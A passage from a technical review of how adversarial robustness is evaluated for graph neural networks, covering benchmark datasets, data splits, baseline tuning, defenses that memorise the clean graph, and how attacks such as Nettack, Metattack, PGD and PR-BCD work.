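The success rate clearly falls overall as degree rises, although the decline is not perfectly smooth and the rates at high degrees vary a lot (at degree 12 in Cora the rate is back up to 47%, with a standard deviation of 41 points). A high success rate on Cora therefore mostly reflects attacks on papers with a handful of citations. It would be risky to assume the same rate for a social network in which a typical user has a hundred contacts, at least if the attacker can change only a few edges per node.

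The third limit is how much the words give away. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, tuned an MLP carefully on seven common datasets and concluded that five of them gain little from graph structure. PubMed is among the five, while Cora and CiteSeer are not. (A journal article by the same three researchers followed in 2026.)

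Their headline comparison puts the tuned MLP at 86.8% on PubMed and a GCN at only 78.8%, but they took the GNN results from earlier papers and do not state the MLP's split. The MLP's score is almost the same as the 86.7% in the table above for training on 48% of the nodes, and the GCN's is close to Kipf and Welling's 79.0% with 20 labels per class. The MLP was probably trained on far more labels, so it is not safe to conclude that it beats the GCN by eight points on PubMed.

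A second experiment by Katsman and colleagues is more convincing, because they tuned both models themselves. They kept the graph fixed and gave the models a growing subset of the word features. On PubMed, the GCN started well ahead, but the gap closed once the models had all 500 features. On CiteSeer, the gap narrowed considerably. On Cora, it stayed at 15 to 20 points for every feature count above 600. They argue that the words "leak" graph information because papers that cite each other use similar words, so a model with enough of the words gains little from the citations.

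When the words in a paper already provide most of the information that its citations would add, a defense can rely more on the words and less on the citations and lose very little accuracy. The same defense might do badly on a graph with poor features, such as a graph of bank accounts where little is known except who paid whom.

### How often an MLP wins in published work

These concerns apply to many papers. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. For each dataset, Ritzert compared the best non-MLP method in each paper with the best MLP result in the collection. In 57.3% of the papers that report on Cornell, the sister dataset of Texas, the best MLP result beat every non-MLP method in the paper. Ritzert found the same pattern on Texas, Wisconsin and Actor, where graph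 methods had no benefit over plain MLPs, and also named PubMed as a dataset where MLPs are hard to beat.

The comparison somewhat favors MLPs. The best of many published results on a tiny test set is probably partly luck, and it may come from a later paper or a different split. Ritzert acknowledges that the leaderboard can mix results from incompatible protocols. If every paper had run a well-tuned MLP on its own splits, the share for Cornell might be lower than 57.3%. But only a very large correction would make Cornell or Texas a good test of whether a model uses edges well. The leaderboard leaves out results under attack, so this comparison covers only clean accuracy, but clean accuracy determines whether a robustness test on the dataset is meaningful.

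The older heterophilous graphs are nevertheless becoming more popular. Ritzert plotted the use of five groups of benchmarks over time. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of the five groups, 42.4% used the group that includes Texas and Squirrel, making it the second most used. This percentage excludes papers that used none of the five groups, so it is not a share of all 885 papers or of all research on graph learning.

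*Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) argues that graph learning will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks, and it raises a more basic objection to the citation graphs. It accepts that drawing an edge when one paper cites another is reasonable, but argues that the edge is not guaranteed to help predict the paper's category and that similarity between the texts might predict it better. It calls for every benchmark to include well-tuned baselines that use only the node features, or a graph built purely from the similarity of those features. For robustness, the second baseline is a useful addition to the MLP because it can pass information between nodes but is unaffected by attacks on the original edges.

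### The case for keeping them

Cora, at least, is worth keeping as a benchmark. It passes the basic test that a GCN should beat an MLP, by a wide margin on every split in the table, and even Katsman and colleagues recommend it. CiteSeer and PubMed pass this test when labels are scarce. Ten years of earlier results also make an odd number on Cora easy to spot, and a student with one graphics card can repeat most of the experiments.

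Computing requirements are a stronger reason to use small graphs for attacks than for ordinary accuracy tests, because many attacks do not scale. FGA and PGD, another gradient-based attack, store a number for every possible pair of nodes. That takes about 30 megabytes for Cora but over 100 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, and both attacks ran out of memory when Ngo and colleagues tried them on ogbn-arxiv. Nettack needed about 20 seconds to attack 50 nodes in Cora with a budget of one edge, and about seven minutes in PubMed. On ogbn-arxiv it took roughly 21 minutes for what appears to be a single node. With a limit of 120 hours per experiment, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three attacks and two models on that graph.

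Some defenses also scale poorly to larger graphs. RUNG and GCORN, which constrains a GCN's weight matrices to make it more stable, each took over 70 minutes to train on PubMed but about two minutes or less on Cora. A study that used only large graphs would have to leave out many of the methods that most need comparing.

Ngo and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same timings. They consider ogbn-arxiv small by industry standards and doubt that an attack that cannot handle it matters much in practice. Both positions seem right for different purposes. A small graph is adequate for checking whether a defense has an obvious flaw, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much damage an attacker could do to a payment network.

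### Alternatives

The best-known replacement is the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of larger datasets with a public leaderboard. Its ogbn-arxiv graph has an average degree of about 14, and the edges clearly help, since the baselines published with OGB reach 71.7% accuracy with a GCN and 55.5% with an MLP. Attacks that can run on this graph are also effective. In Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests, which used a single split, SGA made a GCN misclassify 37% of the target nodes with one changed edge and 59% with five. SGA saves time by using only the part of the graph around its target. However, ogbn-arxiv is still a homophilous citation graph, so it solves the problem of size but not the lack of variety. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues similarly say that OGB does not generally cover heterophilous networks and relies too much on data such as academic citations.

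Platonov and colleagues built five heterophilous graphs to replace the older six. One of their criteria was that the graph structure should help, which they checked with a ResNet, a feature-only network similar to an MLP.

| Graph | Nodes | Average degree | Adjusted homophily | Feature-only | GCN | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 22,662 | 2.9 | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 |
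| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 7.6 | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| Tolokers | 11,758 | 88.3 | 0.09 | 73.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Questions | 48,921 | 6.3 | 0.02 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 78.9 |

The first two graphs are scored by accuracy and the other three by ROC AUC, both in percent. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random node of one class above a random node of the other, so 50 is no better than guessing. The GCN in this table has layers and connections that Kipf and Welling's lacks, which makes it a stronger baseline than the GCN in most robustness papers.

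On all five graphs, a defense that discards the edges would give up some performance, although on Amazon-ratings the GCN's gain from them is under three points. The datasets do not specify what an attack would be. In Minesweeper, the nodes are the squares of a 100-by-100 board and the edges join adjacent squares, so anyone could spot a false edge by looking at the board. In Roman-empire, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, linked if they are adjacent or grammatically related, and an attacker would have to edit the text to change the edges. An attack is more natural in Tolokers, which links crowd workers who have done the same task. The model has to predict which of them the platform banned, and a banned worker has a motive to tamper with the graph, for example by taking on tasks alongside honest workers. But the average degree is 88, so a budget of five edges per node would be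 tiny, and a study would need to choose new budgets.

Two larger benchmarks cover other parts of the problem. GraphBench, a suite from late 2025, has fixed splits and a common tuning procedure for tasks on nodes, edges and whole graphs, which should make clean baselines more trustworthy. It focuses on predictive performance, including on data unlike the training data, rather than on deliberate attacks. The Graph Robustness Benchmark of 2021 includes attacks, but Ngo and colleagues note that it concentrates on global evasion attacks and omits poisoning, targeted attacks and the distinction between homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

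## Splitting the data and establishing clean accuracy

A researcher divides the graph's nodes into training, validation and test sets. The model learns its weights from the labels of the training nodes. The researcher uses the validation nodes to choose everything else, such as the learning rate and when to stop training, and then reports accuracy on the test nodes. Nothing about the model should depend on the test nodes' labels.

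### The splits in use

| Split | Example | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetoid | Cora, whole graph | 140 (20 per class) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Shchur and colleagues | Cora, largest component | 140 (20 per class) | 210 (30 per class) | 2,135 |
| 10/10/80 | Cora, largest component | 248 | 249 | 1,988 |
| Geom-GCN files | Texas | 87 | 59 | 37 |
| Random 60/20/20 | Texas | 109 | 37 | 37 |

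The counts for splits defined by percentages can differ by a node or so, depending on how the code rounds.

The Planetoid split leaves 1,068 of Cora's papers out of the training, validation and test sets. They stay in the graph, but their labels are unused. The split also provides more labels for tuning than for training. PubMed, for example, has 60 training papers and 500 validation papers, which is odd for a test meant to imitate a shortage of labels.

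Most robustness papers use the 10/10/80 split. On Cora, it provides less than twice as many training labels as the Planetoid split. On PubMed, it provides 1,972 instead of 60, about 33 times as many, so PubMed results from the two splits are for very different tasks. Some papers use other proportions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), for example, uses 30% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing.

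Pei and colleagues released ten fixed splits for each graph with their Geom-GCN model. Their paper describes the splits as 60/20/20, but the released files contain 48/32/20. Anyone who uses the files and copies the description overstates the training set by a quarter. A count of the training nodes shows which split is in use. Texas should have about 87 in the released files and about 109 in a true 60/20/20 split. Some researchers draw their own 60/20/20 splits, as Luan and colleagues did for their synthetic graphs.

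The same MLP can score very differently on Texas from one split to the next. Its 81.9% accuracy is an average over the ten released splits, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the ten scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst should be about 15 points apart, or five to six of the 37 test pages. All ten splits use the same proportions, so this variation comes mostly from which pages are in which set. A 60/20/20 split would also add about 22 training pages, which should raise the average. An MLP score from one kind of split is therefore an unreliable baseline for a GNN score from another.

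### A change of split on PubMed

Shchur and colleagues exposed this problem on the citation graphs. They compared the GCN with GAT, GraphSAGE and MoNet, a generalised GCN that learns how to weight neighbours. The original papers used quite different training procedures. The GCN was trained for at most 200 epochs (passes over the training data) and GAT for up to 100,000. MoNet had no early stopping, and GraphSAGE was trained for only ten epochs, in small batches. So a higher score could have come from a better model or just from better training.

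One of their experiments used only two splits, Planetoid's and a random one with the same numbers of nodes:

| Model | Cora, Planetoid | Cora, other | CiteSeer, Planetoid | CiteSeer, other | PubMed, Planetoid | PubMed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 ± 0.8 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 69.5 ± 0.9 | 68.6 ± 1.1 | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 69.5 ± 1.0 |
| GAT | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.6 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 77.0 ± 1.3 | 69.5 ± 0.6 |
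| MoNet | 82.2 ± 0.7 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.6 | 66.8 ± 1.3 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 70.7 ± 0.5 |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4 ± 1.0 | 74.5 ± 0.6 | 67.0 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 1.2 | 76.6 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 0.8 |

On PubMed, the GCN lost 9.5 points and went from first place to a tie for last, while GraphSAGE rose from last to second. On Cora and CiteSeer, GAT was first with the Planetoid split, and the GCN was first with the other split. The ± figures don't capture these differences between splits, because they cover only repeated training on a single split.

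The main experiment used 100 random splits of each of eight datasets, with 20 random sets of starting weights per split, or 2,000 runs for each model and dataset. All the models shared one optimizer, one stopping rule and one grid of settings. The grid had four hidden-layer sizes, five learning rates, seven dropout rates (the share of values that training randomly switches off) and seven strengths of a penalty on large weights, for a total of 980 combinations. GAT had one more dropout rate to tune. A limit on the number of weights kept any model from scoring higher just because it was larger.

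Across these splits, the GCN scored 77.8 ± 2.9% on PubMed. That spread is nearly six times the ± 0.5 from the Planetoid split alone. The 69.5% on the second split is almost three standard deviations below the average, so that split was probably an unlucky draw, and the 9.5-point gap between it and the Planetoid split is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The Planetoid split's 79.0% is not unusual. Relying on any single split is still risky, especially with only 60 training labels.

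Most of the differences between the leading models nearly disappeared. On Cora, GAT averaged 81.8%, the GCN 81.5% and MoNet 81.3%, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Over all eight datasets, the GCN had the best average rank, although it was the oldest and simplest of the four. Starting weights also affected accuracy. On Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers often buy together, GAT scored below 40% in 138 of its 2,000 runs. This pulled its average down to 85.7%, although its typical run was about as good as the other models'.

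One weakness of the study is that Shchur and colleagues never tuned any model for PubMed. They chose each model's settings by average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and reused them on the other six datasets. They also don't state whether that average came from validation or test nodes. Neither weakness explains why the rankings change between the two splits.

### What later work kept and revised

Later authors have largely accepted the argument about splits, but they cite it more often than they repeat the experiment. Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, cite the changed rankings and add that small differences in features, label distribution or settings can also make it hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. Ngo and colleagues followed the same principle in their attack benchmark, using five splits with three runs on each.

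Five splits are far fewer than 100, but attacks take a lot of computation. With 50 target nodes, each combination of model, attack and budget needs 750 attacks and, for poisoning, 750 retrained models. Five shared splits are probably enough to show a large difference between defenses, but they are too few to rank two defenses whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

The 2018 conclusion that GNNs beat every baseline has needed more revision. It held on all eight datasets tested, but none of these was a heterophilous graph like Texas, where an MLP easily beats a GCN. Each simple baseline also used only half of the data. The MLP and logistic regression (a linear classifier) used only the features, while label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, used only the graph. Even without the features, label propagation reached 74.4% on Cora, well above the MLP's 58.2%.

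Delarue and colleagues trained logistic regression on each node's row of the adjacency matrix joined to its features, which makes 4,141 inputs per paper on Cora. They report that this model outperforms basic and sophisticated GNNs over a varied set of graphs. It would be a useful extra baseline for clean accuracy. Unlike the MLP, it doesn't provide a floor for attacked accuracy, because an attacker who changes edges changes its inputs.

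### Tuning every model on the clean graph

A sound procedure for clean accuracy has five steps:

1. Draw several random splits, save the node numbers and use the same splits for every model.
2. Choose a grid of settings for each model, with about as many combinations for the undefended GCN and the MLP as for the new defense.
3. Fix one early-stopping rule for all of them.
4. On each split, train every combination on the clean graph and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.
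5. Retrain the chosen combination from several random starting weights, and only then measure test accuracy.

The second step, tuning the baselines, is the easiest to neglect because researchers have more reason to tune a new defense than its rivals. CiteSeer shows how much this could matter. With 20 labels per class, Kipf and Welling measured 46.5% for an MLP, while Shchur and colleagues measured 59.1%. The GCN's accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 71.9%, so the apparent gain from using the citations fell from about 24 points to 13. Some of the difference must come from the data, because the later study used different splits and only the largest connected component. But Shchur and colleagues also searched for the MLP's best settings separately, which probably helped. An undertuned MLP makes the graph look more useful than it is and sets the floor for attacked accuracy too low.

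Shchur and colleagues stopped training early if the validation loss had not improved for 50 epochs, and restored the weights from the best epoch. Using the same rule for every model matters more than the exact number of epochs. If one model keeps the weights from its last epoch and another keeps those from its best, the comparison partly reflects the stopping rule.

Choosing settings by test accuracy inflates the result even if the settings make no difference. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%. On the 37 test pages of Texas, each measured score has a standard error of about 6.6 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would be about 12 points too high on average. On Cora's 1,988 test papers, it would be less than two points too high. The real inflation is smaller because configurations tend to get the same nodes wrong, but on Texas it could easily exceed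 the gap between two published models. Choosing by validation accuracy inflates the winner's validation score in the same way, so that score can't replace a test score.

Reusing one public split causes the same problem more slowly. Even if each researcher is careful, the field as a whole selects on test nodes when the published models are the ones that happen to do well on the same 1,000 test papers.

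The settings that give a defense the best clean accuracy may not make it the most robust. The researcher can instead tune the defense on attacked validation nodes, as long as the test nodes are not used. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used this approach for early stopping, attacking all the validation nodes after each update and keeping the weights with the lowest loss on the altered graph. The undefended GCN still needs tuning on the clean graph, because it represents what a user without a defense would have.

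### Remembering the clean graph

Measuring robustness in the transductive setting has a specific problem that random splits and careful tuning do not solve. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, which already contains every test node with its true edges. A defense can therefore store that graph and use it in place of the altered version at test time.

In the five-paper example, a GCN with a stored copy would ignore the added edge A–E and use A's original citation, A–B. It would still predict neural networks, however an attack changed the edges.

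Gosch and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. Let $f$ be any GNN, $G$ the clean graph and $\tilde{G}$ an altered one. The modified model $\tilde{f}$ replaces its input with $G$:

$$\tilde{f}(\tilde{G}) = f(G)$$

Because $\tilde{f}$ uses the stored copy, its error under attack equals the clean error of $f$. They also proved that if $f$ has the lowest possible clean error, no model can have a lower error under attack than $\tilde{f}$. The proof relies on the attacker being free to change nothing, which means that a model's error under the worst attack can never be lower than its clean error.

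Training can unintentionally produce something close to such a defense. Adversarial training is a defense that attacks the graph anew at every training step, so that the model learns to classify altered graphs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined it with self-training, in which a first model predicts the labels of all unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these predictions as if they were true. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the labels that the first model predicted for them from the clean graph.

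Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately for a GCN on Cora. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone could even make the model less robust. They then applied both to GPRGNN, a more flexible model that runs an MLP on each node's features and learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. It scored 82.0% on clean Cora and 81.7% after PGD had changed as many edges as the graph contained. The most damaging of the four attacks lowered accuracy only to 80.6%.

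According to Gosch and colleagues, the model behind these seemingly excellent figures had learned to behave like an MLP and had memorised which features went with which predicted label. This is harder to spot than a defense that discards the edges, because such a defense usually loses clean accuracy on Cora. Here, clean accuracy was more than 20 points above that of an ordinary MLP with the same number of labels, because the predicted labels already reflected the citations. Comparing the model's score with an MLP's would therefore not have revealed the problem.

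A nearly flat accuracy curve at very large budgets is a good reason to suspect that a defense relies on memory of the clean graph, and so is any training step that assigns labels to test nodes. Comparing evasion with poisoning is a third check. Under poisoning, the model never sees the clean graph, so a defense that relies on memory should do much worse than under evasion.

By this check, GNNGuard seems not to depend on memorisation. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Cora, Nettack with one changed edge made it misclassify 6.8% of the targets in the evasion setting and 7.5% in the poisoning setting, compared with 29.6% and 33.5% for an undefended GCN. The check is less informative with such small budgets, since changing one edge leaves most of what the model could have memorised intact.

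### Training without the test nodes

The usual remedy is the inductive setting, in which the training graph leaves out the validation and test nodes along with all their edges. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) adopted this setting for a new evasion attack, citing the memorisation problem. It uses three nested graphs. The model trains on the smallest, the second adds the validation nodes for tuning, and the full graph adds the test nodes. The attacker alters only the full graph, so the model never trains on a test node's clean edges and cannot memorise them.

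Gosch and colleagues took 20 labelled nodes per class for training, 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. For Cora's largest component, this gives 140 labelled training papers, 140 validation papers, about 249 test papers and about 1,956 unlabelled ones. Self-training is legitimate with this split because the first model predicts labels only for papers outside the test set.

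Under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%, accuracy on Cora looked quite different from the flat curve of the transductive experiment:

| Model, inductive setting | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.9% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN | 81.8% | 52.0% |
| GPRGNN with self-training | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training | 79.9% | 66.3% |

Under the same attack, the fully trained inductive GPRGNN lost 13.6 points and its transductive counterpart lost 0.4. The comparison isn't exact, because the transductive model had trained against a much stronger attack. Still, the inductive result is more believable, and it supports adversarial training more than the critique might suggest. Adversarial training added 5.5 points to what self-training achieved, and the full combination beat the GCN by 22 points on papers that neither model had seen in training.

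The inductive setting also has limits, because most of the graph is still available during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that a model could undo changes between two training nodes by remembering the original edges, so they require their attack's starting changes to touch at least one node under attack. The budgets also differ from those in the transductive tests. Gosch and colleagues calculate theirs from the degrees of the attacked nodes, so 25% on Cora allows roughly 127 changes instead of the 1,267 that Jin and colleagues allowed. Inductive and transductive scores therefore belong in separate table columns, even if both are labelled "Cora, 25%".

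The choice between the inductive and transductive settings depends on the application. A bank that classifies new accounts as they appear has an inductive problem, and evasion is a natural threat. If a library wants to label a fixed collection once, its problem is transductive, and poisoning is the natural threat because an attacker would have to tamper with the collection before training. Defenses should not be tested with an evasion attack in the transductive setting.

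### Poisoned validation data

Poisoning avoids the memory problem, but if the attacker altered the graph before training, the defender has never seen the clean graph and could not have tuned on it.

As a compromise, Ngo and colleagues choose each model's settings on the clean graph, then retrain the model with the same settings after the attack has altered the graph. They still use the validation nodes for early stopping during retraining. These nodes keep their true labels, but the attack may have changed their edges.

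Skipping a second round of tuning is reasonable for targeted attacks, because changing a few edges around one test node will barely affect validation accuracy, so tuning again would usually lead to the same settings. Tuning again would also multiply the 750 retrained models by the number of configurations in the grid.

Under a global attack with a budget of 25%, keeping the settings tuned on the clean graph could underrate a defense. For GCN-Jaccard, the researcher has to choose the similarity threshold for deleting edges. On the clean graph, a low threshold gives the best validation accuracy because most citations are useful. On the poisoned graph, a higher one probably works better because it removes more of the false edges. Retuning on the poisoned graph is closer to what a real defender would do, and it is practical because a global attack produces only one altered graph per run. The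 GCN should be retuned in the same way. Reporting results with both the clean and the retuned settings would show how much of a defense's advantage depends on tuning after the attack.

An attacker who can change training labels can probably change validation labels too, since both usually come from the same source. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* trains many classifiers on separate portions of the data, so that one false label or edge can mislead only a few of them, and then counts their votes. The only labels it divides are the training labels, so its guarantee seems to assume that the validation labels are clean, at least if the classifiers use them for tuning or early stopping.

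That assumption matters because a defender can learn very little from training accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) replaced labels in Cora with random ones and trained a two-layer GCN for 1,000 epochs. Even when all the labels were random, training accuracy came close to 100%. The paper concludes that a defender may be unable to notice heavy poisoning, and it prefers evasion attacks for that reason. This conclusion is too strong if the defender has even a small set of trustworthy validation labels, because a model trained on random labels should do no better than chance on them. Without such a set, the defender can't notice the damage or tune the model reliably.

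Changes to the evaluation protocol can greatly alter the measured effect of label attacks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), correcting flaws in the usual evaluation changed performance on Cora ML by up to 19.37%, and in some settings the best published attacks were no better than flipping labels at random. Researchers reporting a poisoning result should therefore state which labels and edges the attacker could change, and whether they tuned the models before or after the attack.

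## Choosing and running the attack

In one experiment that Zügner and Günnemann ran on Cora ML, an attack raised a GCN's misclassification rate by 0.4 points. In another, run by Zügner and colleagues, an attack lowered the share of target papers that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. The experiments differed mainly in what the attacker could do. The first attacker could change 1% of all edges to lower accuracy across the whole graph, while the second could make more changes around a single paper than that paper had neighbours.

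### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. It involves six choices:

- What the attacker can change. Most studies allow only edges. Nettack can also switch word features on and off, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, also covers attackers who add fake nodes.
- Which nodes the attacker controls: the target itself (a direct attack) or only other nodes (an influencer attack).
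- When the change happens: before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion).
- How much can change. This is the budget, sometimes with extra rules. Metattack, for example, never leaves a node without edges.
- What the attacker knows. In Ngo and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows the labels and the model's weights, a gray-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the model, and a black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the labels.
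- What the attacker wants: lower accuracy over the whole test set, or an error on one chosen node.

These choices can change the result greatly. When Zügner and colleagues restricted Nettack to altering five random neighbours of each target, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly, compared with 1% under the direct attack. Limited knowledge of the graph also weakens an attack. When Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack change 10% of the edges in Cora ML, the GCN's misclassification rate rose from 16.6% to 34.5%, but it rose only to 21.2% when the attacker could see just 30% of the nodes.

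If an attacker can change both edges and features, the researcher also has to decide how much each change counts against the attack budget. Zügner and Günnemann counted both equally on CiteSeer, and the combined attack did slightly less damage than changing edges alone (37.2% misclassified, compared with 38.6%). Changing a single word usually has less effect than changing a citation, so feature changes are a poor use of the budget when both count equally.

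### Evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems

Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, $X$ the features, $y$ the labels and $f_\theta$ a model with weights $\theta$. Let $\Phi(A)$ be the set of graphs that the threat model allows. Mujkanovic and colleagues write an evasion attack as

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A},X),\,y\big)$$

The model's weights come from training on the clean graph and stay fixed during the attack. The attacker looks for the allowed graph $\tilde{A}$ that maximizes a loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$, which should increase as predictions get worse.

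A poisoning attack has a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A},X),\,y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X),\,y\big)$$

The attacker wants the candidate graph whose trained model performs worst. Checking a candidate exactly requires training a model on it.

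The attacker usually doesn't know the test labels in $y$, so Zügner and Günnemann replace them with the predictions of a model trained on the clean graph.

With a budget of $\Delta$ changes, $\tilde{A}$ and $A$ may differ in at most $2\Delta$ entries, because an undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. Counting the entries that differ is a quick way to check that an attack stayed within its budget.

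An attack can't try every allowed graph because there are too many. On Cora's largest component, a budget of one change allows 3.1 million graphs, one for each pair of papers. With a budget of 253 changes, the number of graphs has more than 1,100 digits. The standard attacks use different methods to avoid trying them all.

### Random edges as a control

A random attack shows how much damage an attacker can do within the budget without choosing edges carefully. Jin and colleagues add random false edges, up to the number of edges already in the graph. Code that flips random pairs of nodes also mostly adds edges, because only about one pair in 600 has an edge to delete.

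DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a stronger control. Each change randomly either deletes an edge between two nodes of the same class or adds one between nodes of different classes. This requires every true label, including those of the test nodes, which is more information than most attackers would have. Even so, with 5% of Cora ML's edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%.

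With large budgets, the control can do a lot of damage. Zügner and colleagues added random links from each target to papers in other classes, with a budget of the target's degree plus two. This lowered the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 61%. Without any search, the random links did about a third of the damage that Nettack did in the same experiment.

### Nettack

Nettack attacks one node at a time. It first trains a surrogate model on the clean graph. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so its scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN formula and $W$ combines the weights of both layers. Nettack then computes how far the highest-scoring wrong class would lead the target node's original class after each allowed change. It makes the change that gives the largest lead, recomputes the scores on the new graph and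 repeats until the budget runs out.

The five-paper example is small enough to do this by hand, with its one layer instead of two. Paper A belongs to the neural networks class, so the score is A's genetics output minus its neural networks output. The score starts at −0.354, and the prediction flips once the score is above zero.

| Change | Score for A |
|---|---|
| Add A–E | +0.045 |
| Delete A–B | 0.000 |
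| Add B–E | −0.316 |
| Add C–D or C–E, or delete D–E | −0.354 |
| Delete B–C or B–D | −0.408 |
| Add A–D | −0.577 |
| Add A–C | −0.622 |

Adding A–E is the best of the ten possible changes and the only one that flips the prediction.

On a real graph, the search is fast because a two-layer model's prediction depends only on nodes within two steps of the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time, so Nettack doesn't have to multiply the whole matrices again. The running time grows in proportion to the budget and to the number of nodes the attacker controls.

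These scores are exact for the surrogate, which is an advantage over gradients. A gradient measures the effect of adding a tiny fraction of an edge, but an attacker has to add a whole one. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the scores and found that the gradients often had the wrong size and sometimes the wrong sign.

Nettack keeps its surrogate model's weights fixed during the search, so it solves the evasion problem. Researchers also use it for poisoning, by training a new model on the altered graph. This works well for targeted attacks, and retrained models still misclassified nearly every target of the direct attack.

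### Metattack

Metattack addresses the two-level poisoning problem directly by differentiating a surrogate's final loss back through every step of its training, each of which uses the graph. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how a slight change in each entry of the adjacency matrix would change the loss after training.

If $g_{uv}$ is the meta-gradient of the attacker's loss for nodes $u$ and $v$, and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, the score for flipping the pair is

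$$S(u,v) = g_{uv}\,(1-2a_{uv})$$

The bracket reverses the sign for existing edges, since an attacker can only delete those. Metattack flips the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats. Zügner and Günnemann trained for 100 steps per change, so the 1,267 changes in a 25% budget on Cora take 126,700 training steps.

The Meta-Self variant computes the attacker's loss on the unlabelled nodes, using predicted labels, while Meta-Train uses the labelled training nodes. On Cora ML, about 80% of Meta-Self's changes added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. But DICE also adds edges between classes and does much less damage, so the choice of edges must matter too.

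Metattack lowers accuracy mainly by corrupting the weights a model learns. Zügner and Günnemann used it to change 25% of Cora ML's edges. Weights trained on the clean graph still gave more than 80% accuracy on the poisoned graph, but weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only about 50% on the clean graph. Almost any model would therefore look robust if a graph from Metattack were used for an evasion test, where the model is trained on the clean graph and attacked afterward.

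The method needs memory for every pair of nodes, which limits it to roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. An approximate version for larger graphs doesn't store the whole training run, but it can be much weaker. With 5% of CiteSeer's edges changed, the approximate Meta-Self raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 28.5% on the clean graph to only 28.6%, while the exact version raised it to 34.6%.

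The choice of attack affects the common comparison between datasets. Jin and colleagues used the exact Meta-Self on Cora and CiteSeer but the approximate version on PubMed. At a budget of 25%, their GCN's accuracy was 75.5% on PubMed and 47.5% on Cora. PubMed may be harder to attack, but the attack used on it was also weaker.

### PGD and PR-BCD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers all possible changes at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision to flip it. Their attack has four steps:

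1. Adjust all the numbers in the direction that makes the model's predictions worse.
2. Lower them if their total is over the budget. To do this, subtract the same amount from every number and replace any negative results with zero.
3. Repeat these two steps, 200 times in their experiments.
4. Treat the numbers as probabilities, draw 20 random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that is within the budget.

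As an example of the second step, suppose the budget is one change and three pairs have the numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.35 from each gives 0.55, 0.45 and −0.05. Setting the negative number to zero makes the total 1, which equals the budget.

PGD is best suited to evasion attacks. Xu and colleagues extended it to poisoning by alternating between changing the graph and updating the weights, but Mujkanovic and colleagues say this is weaker than reusing the graph from an evasion attack. They had more success with Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to Metattack's meta-gradients.

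Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), avoids PGD's memory problem on large graphs by working on a random block of node pairs. After each step it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with new random ones. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) calls this "survival-of-the-fittest" and uses PR-BCD with meta-gradients for poisoning.

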